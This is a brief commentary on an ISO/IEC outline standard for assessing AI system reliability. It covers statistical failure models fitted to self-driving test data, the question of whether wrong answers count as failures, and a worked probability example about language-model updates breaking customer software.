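ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), an outline for a new standard, proposes to estimate failure-free operation from failure records, using one of several models, such as the Weibull distribution. It cites an analysis of test drivers' interventions in self-driving cars, in which a Gompertz curve fitted the data from Waymo and Cruise, a Weibull curve fitted Pony AI's, and a Musa–Okumoto curve fitted Zoox's. An operator therefore can't pick a curve in advance and trust its forecasts. The project has since become ISO/IEC TS 25570, which is listed as a working draft.

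One of its examples, a rule engine for a bank, needs more explanation. The engine had passed extensive testing, yet its measured probability of running for an hour without failure was 10⁻⁸. Taken literally, that means a failure about every three minutes, which the testing would almost certainly have revealed.

The outline is also unclear about whether wrong answers count as reliability failures. It says that reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is factually correct or safe, but it counts a scheduling agent's overlapping meetings as reliability failures. Counting wrong answers is more useful, because otherwise the insurance company could sort claims badly for eight days and report perfect reliability.

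Its most practical example is a customer who rents a language model and can't predict when an update will break their software, but can count the updates that have. If three did in the past year and the rate stays the same, the chance of getting through the next three months without another breakage is e^(−0.75), or 47%.
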